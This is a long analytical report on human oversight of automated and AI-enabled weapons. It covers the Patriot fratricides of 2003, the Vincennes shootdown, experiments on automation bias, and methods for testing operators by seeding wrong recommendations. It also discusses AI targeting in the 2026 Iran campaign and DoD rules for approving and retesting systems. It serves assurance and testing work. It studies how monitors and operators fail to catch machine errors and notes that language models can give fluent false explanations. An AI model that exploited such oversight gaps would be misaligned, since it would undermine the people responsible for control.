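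In March 2003, a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the Patriot shootdowns.

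Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

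The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not terminated the engagement after launch, but Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight. The standby procedure had added a human step without making its effect clear to the person taking it. Testers could have exposed this in a rehearsal by putting a false track on the screen, giving the same order and asking each member of the crew what would happen next.

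In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, but Iraq fired no more of them at the areas Patriot was defending.

### What the reviews found

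The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode IV, the military IFF system, performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators "were trained to trust the system's software". With about 60 batteries and 41,000 friendly sorties, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors were likely.

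The Board recommended fixing Mode IV, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and improving the links between systems. It also wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It still thought heavy missile attacks would require automatic operation. It expected that in future wars crews would have to engage missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew would then need the speed of automatic operation for some tracks and human judgement for others on the same screen.

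The Army Research Laboratory began its own study in 2004 at the request of Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who was worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation". Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent, had been fratricides. With so few engagements, the underlying rate per engagement could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The rate per friendly sortie, which measures the danger to each flight, was two shootdowns in 41,000, or about 49 in a million. That is 20 times the limit of 2.4 in a million used in the earlier example.

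Hawley attributes the crews' position to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what they can without considering how this affects the people who remain. Patriot's operators had to handle whatever the software could not. Designers and testers paid little attention to what those tasks were, or whether people could do them. Earlier operational tests had shown that the software misclassified some tracks. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested this, and their training did not cover the problem.

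The training emphasised set drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not operate such a deadly weapon.

Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he was not a neutral observer. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the automatic protocol and the crews' training, and it finished its work in June 2004, four months before the laboratory first reported. The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, so both sets of findings describe weaknesses that probably contributed.

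### Why monitoring takes more expertise

Hawley argues that operators need more skill when a system is automatic, because automation handles the routine cases and leaves people with the unusual ones, which they rarely practise. To recognise a wrong answer, operators have to understand how the software reaches its answers. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After hours of watching a quiet screen, operators may have only a few seconds to work out what is happening.

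Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He still accepts a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once. During such an attack, operators who distrust the software may intervene too often and let missiles through.

The Army made some changes after 2003. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before Patriot engages a track. Unlike in the standby procedure, the operator must decide about a particular object. The Army also began teaching operators how to question the software's classifications.

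A test of new Patriot software in 2006 gave mixed results. The Army added a coordination centre at battalion headquarters so that engagement decisions would no longer depend on two people in a van. However, training for the test fell behind, and Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side, reports that simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent". Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems. The poor training also made it hard for testers to tell whether a bad decision came from the new design or from a crew that had not learned it.

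Hawley recommends years of practice on difficult cases with expert instructors. A demonstration of such training gave positive results, but his article includes no error rates for crews with and without it. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and he wrote that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably was in many respects unreasonable. If he is right, a programme can't assume that more training will make the operator an adequate safeguard, and it has to measure what the trained operator can do.

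### Misread data on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing in a civil air corridor and sending a civilian IFF code.

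One operator had also reported a military IFF code. According to the inquiry, he had probably left his equipment set to query the area around the airport, which military aircraft also used, and received another aircraft's reply. After someone identified the track as an F-14, crew members reported that it was descending, although the system's data showed it climbing. The inquiry attributed these mistaken reports to stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to their expectations.

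Later critics put more of the blame on the ship's design and command. The large displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle. The airliner's track number had also changed, and some analysts think the captain asked about the old number, which by then belonged to another aircraft that really was descending. In 1989 David Carlson, who had commanded a nearby frigate, criticised the cruiser's aggressiveness in the naval journal Proceedings, and in 1992 Newsweek reported that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters.

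The official finding and the criticism of the displays are compatible, because a system can hold correct data and still make it hard for a stressed crew to use. Hawley lists the Vincennes among the incidents that should have alerted Patriot's developers to problems with human control. However, Patriot's crews acted on false classifications from the software, whereas people on the Vincennes made the false identification themselves and overlooked correct data.

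### Calibrated trust

Telling operators to trust the software less might have helped in 2003, but on the Vincennes it could have made the crew even less likely to believe the altitude data. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. An operator with calibrated trust might accept the altitude reading while questioning a hostile label based on a missing IFF reply.

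*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Department's developmental testers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from the quality of the system. But it adopts a definition of trustworthiness that covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A classifier could protect its data perfectly and still label friendly aircraft hostile. To judge whether operators' trust is calibrated, testers need the classifier's error rate in each kind of situation and a record of how often operators accept its labels in that situation.

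Signal-detection theory helps separate better judgement from a general change in trust. It uses two rates, the share of correct recommendations that an operator accepts and the share of wrong ones:

d′ = z(correct advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 1.64. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. An operator who only becomes more suspicious accepts less of both kinds, and d′ stays the same.

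The table applies this to the earlier Iraq example, with 9 missiles and a classifier that produces an average of 4.1 false hostile labels. The acceptance rates are invented.

| Crew | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Friendly aircraft engaged | Missiles not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Told to trust less | 80% | 21% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
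| Better at checking | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

On average, the more suspicious crew engages 1.2 fewer friendly aircraft but leaves 1.3 more missiles unengaged. Commanders might accept that trade-off if the missiles were inaccurate, but probably not if they carried chemical weapons. The third crew avoids the trade-off because it has better information or knows how to use it.

### Experiments on automation bias

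Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated aid. It can lead people to miss a problem because the aid gave no warning, or to follow wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both errors in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Participants with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they knew the instruments were reliable and could see that the advice contradicted them.

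In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment closer to weapon control, in which participants matched enemy targets with friendly weapons. Wrong recommendations from the automation made their decisions less accurate, and more so when the automation was more reliable overall. Improving a classifier may therefore help less than expected. Suppose its errors fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but operators now accept 60 per cent of them instead of 40. Errors that get past the operator then fall from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent of all classifications, a reduction of a quarter instead of a half.

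In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some operators worse at judging its advice.

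None of these experiments tested professional missile crews, who have more training but also face greater stress and stronger pressure to follow procedures. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This is evidence against relying on warnings and brief courses, but weaker evidence against Hawley's proposal of years of practice, which few experiments could reproduce.

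### Time to understand and veto

A test of oversight should begin by comparing the time operators have with the time they need. The time they have runs from when the recommendation appears on screen to the last moment a veto still works.

At the port, a drone flying at 45 metres per second is detected 3 kilometres away. The defence must fire before the drone comes within 1 kilometre, which gives it 44 seconds. The software may use 2 of these seconds, leaving 42 for the operator. Suppose that, on average, operators take 5 seconds to notice the recommendation, 12 to examine the camera picture, 20 to call the police drone desk and 2 to refuse consent. This adds up to 39 seconds, so the design seems to work.

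But if the total varies with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about 38 per cent of the checks will take longer than 42 seconds. For 95 per cent to finish in time, the average would have to fall to about 25 seconds. Showing police flights on the operator's screen could replace the 20-second call with a 3-second glance and reduce the average to 22 seconds. Telling operators to work faster would probably make them skip the call.

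If an operator runs out of time, the battery fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. Testers should therefore measure the two modes separately, even if the screen and the crew are the same. They should also measure how quickly any added staff can make decisions. The Army's battalion coordination centre was supposed to improve crews' understanding of the situation, but Hawley points out that the Army also had to show that the centre could decide quickly enough.

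### Seeding wrong recommendations

Testers can measure oversight by inserting wrong recommendations into a simulated air battle. For each one, they should write down beforehand what evidence would reveal the error and when the operator could see it. If the evidence is an aircraft's flight plan, for example, and it arrives after the deadline for a decision, the operator's failure to catch the error would be a fault in the system's design.

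The errors should be plausible, such as an aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile or a missile track created by interference. Testers should also label some real threats friendly, to see whether operators notice threats the system has missed. In at least part of the test, most recommendations to treat a track as hostile should be correct, because otherwise a crew that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

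The frequency of the errors matters as well. In the Iraq example, the whole force of 60 batteries would see about 13 hostile labels in 30 days, an average of one per battery every 137 days. A crew could wait months for its first hostile label, and nearly a third of such labels would be wrong. A test with twenty hostile labels an hour would not reproduce that situation.

A realistic test watch might consist of eight hours of ordinary traffic with one wrong recommendation near the end. Each watch yields only one observation per crew, and the crew's next watch is less realistic because they now expect a wrong recommendation. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that operators accept fewer than 1 in 20 wrong recommendations would require 59 crews, all of which reject the one they are shown. That is about the number of batteries in the entire 2003 deployment.

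Testers can combine a few long, quiet watches with many short, busy sessions. Suppose crews catch 90 of 100 wrong recommendations in the busy sessions but only 12 of 20 in the quiet watches. The 90 per cent figure would then overstate how many errors crews catch on normal duty, but testers can still use the busy sessions to learn which kinds of error crews find hardest to catch.

Workload also has to vary. In some sessions the crew should handle many tracks, answer the radio and deal with a failed link to headquarters, and in others it should have almost nothing to do. The Defense Science Board found that batteries were isolated, which is a reason to test crews without help from headquarters.

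Testers should use ordinary crews who have completed the training the service intends to provide. Specialists will produce better results than the service can expect in the field, and crews who have missed part of their training may produce worse ones. Testers should measure the crews' skill before the trial and report it with the results. In 2011, Armed Forces Journal quoted the Pentagon's chief operational tester as saying that a recent Patriot test had shown that operators needed more expertise than the Army's training standard required. This finding concerns the weapon as well as the training, because the Army would be fielding the two together.

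Testers should report decision times and separate rates for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice, because a single agreement rate can hide a complete lack of oversight. If 990 of 1,000 recommendations are correct, an operator who approves them all without looking will be right 99 per cent of the time. Questionnaires are not enough either. Hawley found that testers relied on them heavily, but operators who are new to a system often don't know what they are missing.

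### What a learned component changes

Operators can learn to expect faults that follow a known pattern. If Patriot's written rules tend to confuse aircraft on certain flight paths with missiles, instructors can explain why and crews can practise the case. A trained classifier may make errors with no pattern that people recognise, such as mislabelling one drone in haze but not a similar one beside it. Crews then don't know which labels to double-check.

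Retraining a classifier can also make operators' experience misleading. Suppose the port's first classifier makes most of its errors at dusk, so operators check it carefully then. A new version fixes the dusk errors but makes more errors at noon. Overall accuracy improves, but operators still check most carefully at dusk. After an update like this, testers should test the new version with experienced crews as well as new recruits, because the experienced crews may miss more of the new errors.

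A confidence score can direct attention to doubtful labels, but only if most errors have low scores. Testers should include wrong labels with high scores, like those of the overconfident Air Force target-recognition program. If every seeded error has a low score, crews can pass by checking only low-scoring labels, and the test will not show what happens when a wrong label has a high score.

Language models can make oversight harder because they add fluent explanations, and a false explanation can be as clear as a true one. A model may also give a sensible reason that had no part in producing the label. An article in War on the Rocks warns that well-written recommendations with precise coordinates could make operators too deferential. It cites a benchmark on which leading models invented information in 27 to 85 per cent of answers to short factual questions. Those questions were not about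 military targets, so the percentages don't transfer to targeting.

To test an explanation, evaluators can show comparable crews the same recommendations with and without it. The table gives invented results.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Label with explanation | 95% | 60% | 1.4 |

In this example, operators accept more correct advice when they see explanations, and would probably say the explanations are helpful. But they also accept more wrong advice and are slightly worse at telling correct advice from wrong. Pomales and Charnetzki include explainable models in a checklist of requirements for trustworthy systems. A programme could meet that requirement with the second display, so the checklist needs to be backed by a test of this kind.

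### A thousand targets in a day

The scale of the 2026 war with Iran raised similar questions about human review. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the US military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of its tools was Palantir's Maven Smart System, software for combining intelligence and planning strikes, which used Anthropic's language model Claude.

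One thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Averages over longer periods were slower. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) gives 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or one every 173 seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every 253 seconds. These averages are for the whole force and don't measure how long a person spent reviewing each target.

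Accounts differ on what the software did. War on the Rocks states that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says only that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, which summarises a Washington Post report, says the system suggested hundreds of targets while planners were preparing the attack. These sources therefore support the number of strikes better than the claim that software produced all the targets that day. If planners had approved many of the targets earlier, they could have spent days reviewing them.

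The time per target also depends on how many people shared the work. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get 29 minutes of staff time. With 2,000 people, each would get 48 hours. The exercises don't show how many people reviewed targets in the Iran campaign, so the 86-second average could reflect either a hurried review or a long one.

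The Department says that people remained in charge. Capt. Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Manson that AI helped with the initial screening of data so that analysts could focus on higher-level analysis and verification. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *US hits over 5,500 targets in Iran*. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

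Cooper's statements can both be true, since software can collect data in seconds and leave people more time to judge it. But neither he nor Hawkins said how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent or how often they rejected one. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up. Without review records, outsiders can't tell whether people kept up.

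The best public accuracy figures are from 2024, before the war. War on the Rocks reports that Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in Army evaluations, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Either figure may have changed since, and neither measures how well analysts perform when using Maven.

The combination could be worse than analysts alone. Suppose the software is right 60 per cent of the time, and analysts accept 95 per cent of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. Even if they find the correct answer every time they reject a wrong one, their combined accuracy is:

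0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 77%

That is below the 84 per cent that analysts achieved alone, though the combination might be much faster. An evaluation should therefore measure the software alone, people alone and people with the software, all on the same cases and with the same time limits.

The time limits matter because intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to the same article. Giving each decision ten minutes of review would require about 167 reviewers or teams working at once. A programme that adopts the goal should state how many reviewers or teams it will have.

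More time would not help reviewers whose information is out of date. On the first day of the war on Iran, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. AI's role in the strike is unclear, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Media reports cited by Al-Monitor say the school's building was previously part of a military complex. Three senators have asked for an investigation into reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in the strike, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes this.

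Whatever the cause at Minab, evaluators can test for this kind of error by adding a school that was once a military building to a simulated target list. They leave the old label in the main database and show the new use only in recent imagery. They then record how many reviewers look at the imagery and how many approve the target. Reviewers who see only the old database entry will probably confirm the mistake, even with unlimited time.

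## Approving a system and retesting it after changes

After testing, an approver has to decide whether the results justify putting the weapon into service. Those results come from one version of the system in one set of conditions. Developers retrain models, suppliers replace parts and units move to new locations, so the approver also needs rules for when old results no longer apply.

### What an approver has to see

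Directive 3000.09 requires some autonomous weapons to pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Department of Defense lists what the officials must verify before fielding, but not what evidence should satisfy them. The right-hand column lists some suggested evidence.

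| What the officials must verify before fielding | Evidence worth asking for |
|---|---|
| Tests and training have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement | Results from ordinary crews who received some wrong recommendations |
| Tests covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions | Error rates for each kind of object, and a list of conditions that nobody tested |
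| The developer can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour | A timed rehearsal, from the discovery of an error to a tested correction in the field |
| Somebody will monitor changes in the environment, the input data and the system's use | The name of the responsible unit and the readings that would make it act |
| Lawyers have completed a legal review | The version and the uses that the lawyers considered |

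Fast reprogramming can conflict with thorough testing. Even if a contractor retrains a model overnight, crews still have the faulty version until someone tests and installs the new one. The Patriot software patch reached Dhahran the day after a Scud hit a barracks there, which is a reason to include delivery when rehearsing an update.

The Department exempts four kinds of weapons from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. The third is similar weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, and the fourth is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

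A ship's close-range gun would usually be exempt, and so would the port's drone defence if it protected a staffed military base. These exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on how its software works. The military could therefore replace a battery's written classification rules with a neural network without needing the senior review. The directive's testing requirements still apply to exempt weapons, so for most air defences the tests are a more important check than the review.

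In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver covers the paragraph that requires the review and the section that describes it. The testing requirements are in a different section, so they still apply.

### The manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds more detailed rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It separates the data into four sets. Developers use the first to train the model and the second to adjust the training. They share the third with testers so that both can measure the finished model the same way. Only testers have access to the fourth, which must not share any example with the other three and should represent real operations, including conditions absent from the training data.

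The withheld set protects against a model that does well only on familiar examples, but it becomes less effective if testers report detailed results on it after every retraining, because the contractor gradually learns what it contains. The manual calls for the set to become more comprehensive over time, which helps if testers add new recordings faster than they reveal old ones.

Test plans must also state when, how and how often developers train each model, and how they track versions. The programme manager must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs another operational test. Testers must support monitoring that detects changes in the input data, and a way to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

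The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes language models. The Department says it will add them when test methods mature. Operational testers therefore have a detailed manual for an image classifier but not for a language model that suggests targets, even though the language model may be harder to test.

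### Rules under revision, and the British approach

Both documents may have changed since the versions described here, which date from January 2023 and December 2024. A senior official said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating, and the 90-day deadline that the president's June memorandum set for a new version passed on 3 September. A programme should check the Department's directives website for later versions before relying on these provisions.

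GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the Department moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025. The directive had divided the requirements for AI and non-AI elements between these two officials. Having one report to the other should make it easier to settle who tests the connection between a model and the rest of the weapon.

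Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, whose first part appeared in 2024. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each organisation within the ministry has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer in response to the policy. The officer makes sure that the organisation has the processes, policies and escalation methods to show that it has addressed the ministry's ethical principles for AI.

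The British policy, JSP 936, covers AI throughout the ministry, while the American directive covers autonomy in weapons. The directive applies even to an automatic gun that runs on hand-written rules, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover software that only proposes targets from a headquarters.

A sensible system would have both the American review and a permanent officer in each organisation. The review's advantage is that named officials must approve a particular weapon at two fixed points, whereas an officer who checks that good processes exist has not necessarily checked that a given weapon passed its tests. But the officer is better placed to notice what happens after approval, when a model changes.

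### Deciding what a change invalidates

The directive requires tests of any change made after initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features still work. It requires additional tests for a new or revised "operating state", such as searching, tracking or firing. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

These triggers suit conventional software better than trained models. A retrained classifier may label tracks differently while leaving every state and transition unchanged. A programme that checked only for new states would miss the difference.

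The manual leaves it to each programme to choose its own criteria. The following procedure is one way to do so.

The programme first fixes exactly what it wants to field by recording the version of the model's parameters, the training data, the threshold, the software that prepares the inputs, the sensor and the processor. Training usually includes random steps, so two runs on the same data can produce different models, according to the manual. An approval should therefore cover one particular set of parameters, and a retrained model counts as a new model.

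Evaluators then check whether the evidence for each claim in the assurance case depended on the part that changed. If it did, that evidence is no longer valid, and a new test must replace it.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Regression tests | Full retest if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Error rates, meaning of its confidence scores, crews' success at catching its errors | Old and new versions on the same recordings, with separate results for each critical class; timing on the weapon's computer | It adds a class of object, or crews have to learn new habits |
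| Data | Nothing until the developer retrains, unless the test labels were wrong | Old scores recalculated with corrected labels | The corrected scores break a limit |
| Threshold | Both error rates, crews' workload | Error rates recalculated from stored scores; a busy hour replayed through the whole chain | Crews get more alerts than they handled in testing |
| Sensor | Error rates, position accuracy, time stamps | Old and new sensors side by side on the same flights | It measures something different, such as heat instead of visible light |
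| Processor | Timing, resistance to heat, and error rates if the developer converted the model | The same inputs on both processors; a long, hot run at full load | Labels change in critical cases, or outputs come close to the deadline |
| Mission | Anything that depended on the old targets, traffic, weather or rules | Recordings from the new area | Almost always |

Some of these changes are easy to overlook. A threshold may be a single number in a settings file, but it affects every label. If testers kept the classifier's scores, they can calculate the error rates for a new threshold without running the model again.

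Moving a model to a new processor can change its labels as well as its timing. Developers often compress a model to fit a smaller computer, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and the compressed model may label objects near the boundary between two classes differently. If the label changes for 30 of 30,000 recorded flights, testers can examine each of the 30.

A weapon may need a senior review when its mission changes, even if its software stays the same. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, so a battery approved to defend a base would need a senior review before it could select and attack targets elsewhere. The senior officials must also review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those they approved. The directive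 does not quantify "substantially", so the original approval should state its limits in figures.

If a rule allows each update to raise the false hostile rate by up to 5 per cent, ten updates could raise it by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63) without any of them breaking the rule. Evaluators should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that passed a full operational test. They should also order a full retest if a regression test fails and nobody can explain why.

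A version that passes can first run in the field without any authority. It receives the same live data as the old version, and testers log where the two disagree, but operators see only the old version's labels. This tests the new model on real data at little risk, but it doesn't show how crews will react to its labels.

The old version should stay available after the switch. Going back to it means also restoring its threshold and input software, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. Testers should practice switching back before anyone needs to do it.

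### A better average and more dangerous errors

Suppose the port's contractor retrains the classifier on a year of new footage. Testers run the old and new versions on 10,000 recordings that the contractor has never seen. Of these, 800 show flights by helicopters that carry crews to ships offshore. Helicopters are a critical class because misclassifying one could kill everyone on board.

| Object | Recordings | Correct, old version | Correct, new version | Labelled "attack drone", old | Labelled "attack drone", new |
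|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6,000 | 5,700 | 5,880 | 20 | 5 |
| Survey drones | 3,000 | 2,790 | 2,910 | 28 | 8 |
| Helicopters | 800 | 792 | 768 | 2 | 14 |
| Attack drones | 200 | 190 | 192 | 190 | 192 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,472 | 9,750 | 240 | 219 |

The Department of Defense manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as metrics for test plans. Accuracy rises from 94.7 to 97.5 per cent. Precision, the share of "attack drone" labels that are correct, rises from 79 per cent (190 ÷ 240) to 88 per cent (192 ÷ 219). Recall, the share of real attack drones that the classifier finds, rises from 95 to 96 per cent. The total number of false attack labels also falls, from 50 to 27.

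The new version mislabels helicopters as attack drones seven times as often as the old one, although a summary with the figures above would support immediate approval. If 20 helicopters a day fly near the port, the old version makes this mistake about once every 20 days and the new one about once every three days.

Suppose the requirement allows at most 1 per cent of helicopter flights to get this label. That limit is loose for aircraft with people on board and makes sense only if later steps check transponders and flight plans. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent, a version can make no more than three errors in a test of 800 flights. The old version passes with two errors, and the new one fails with 14.

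The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If one of the two helicopters that misled the old version also misled the new one, the versions differ on 14 flights, and on 13 of these only the new version made the mistake. Two equally good versions would produce a result at least this bad for the new one about once in 1,100 tests (15 ÷ 16,384). This assumes that the flights are independent, so testers should check that the 13 errors don't all involve the same helicopter on the same foggy afternoon.

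The programme should keep the old version in service. Raising the new version's threshold might save the helicopters, but the new version would then miss more attack drones, so testers would have to check both limits again. Retraining with more helicopter footage may work better. If testers give the contractor the failed recordings for diagnosis, they can no longer use those recordings as withheld data.

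Collecting 800 new helicopter flights takes 40 days. A programme short of time could instead run a zero-failure test, which needs only about 300 flights, or 15 days. But a model as good as the old version, with a true error rate of 0.25 per cent, would pass the shorter test only 47 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the longer one. With the shorter test, the programme is therefore more likely to rework a good model unnecessarily.

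### Ten projects and an understaffed office

The GAO survey gives a rough idea of how well American programmes are prepared for such decisions. According to GAO, the Department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The survey covered ten of them, with ten military services, agencies and commands each reporting on one project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post that summarises the report, says GAO does not consider the results representative of the whole Department.

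KJZZ reported that six teams had identified operational risks. This is the least worrying of its reported results, since testing is supposed to find risks. It would be more useful to know whether the other four teams had looked for any. Testers will find it harder to turn the responsible-AI tenets into pass-or-fail tests in the four projects whose requirements were not aligned with those tenets.

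A bigger concern is that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after fielding. Without monitoring, a programme may not find out that the traffic or the input data have changed, and so may not retest the system. The projects at an early stage may still have time to arrange monitoring. It requires data recorders, network links and contract terms, which are cheaper to include in the design than to add later.

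Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not a formal instruction. A weapons programme that ignored them could still be breaking a Department of Defense directive, because the directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, which builds on the same tenets.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, and that the office responsible had filled only three of its ten positions by February. A council that was supposed to share solutions between services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four parts of the Department told GAO that more collaboration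 could have helped with problems they had during the gap.

GAO recommended that the Department create a charter for the council and address the office's staffing. The Department agreed with both recommendations, but a GAO representative told the reporter of the KJZZ story that it had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had earlier told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

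According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force also told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This would undermine the first step of the change procedure. A programme that can't find out what a supplier changed has to assume that all the evidence about the model is no longer valid.

### Cuts to the operational test office

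Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for testing changes after the initial operational test and decides when a changed system needs further operational tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support.

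Hegseth's memo justified the reorganisation on grounds of efficiency, saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The military services' own test agencies carry out most of the trials, so cutting staff at the central office does not necessarily reduce the number of missile shots or exercises.

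The loss is more likely to affect the review of test plans and results. In the port example, a reviewer had to notice one bad row in a table whose totals had all improved. Someone also has to ask why the recordings include so few foggy days, or whether the contractor has seen them before. The service that wants the weapon may have less reason to ask. It is hard to tell from outside whether the smaller office has missed such problems, and the number of staff isn't enough to show it. But the same office wrote the manual on testing AI, where it promised procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI that specialists still need to develop.

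### The dispute over speed

Those who want faster approval argue that delay also leads to deaths. Unidentified drones have flown over American bases, and a base that waits for a perfect defence is undefended in the meantime. Hegseth made this argument more generally in January 2026, saying that the national-security risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

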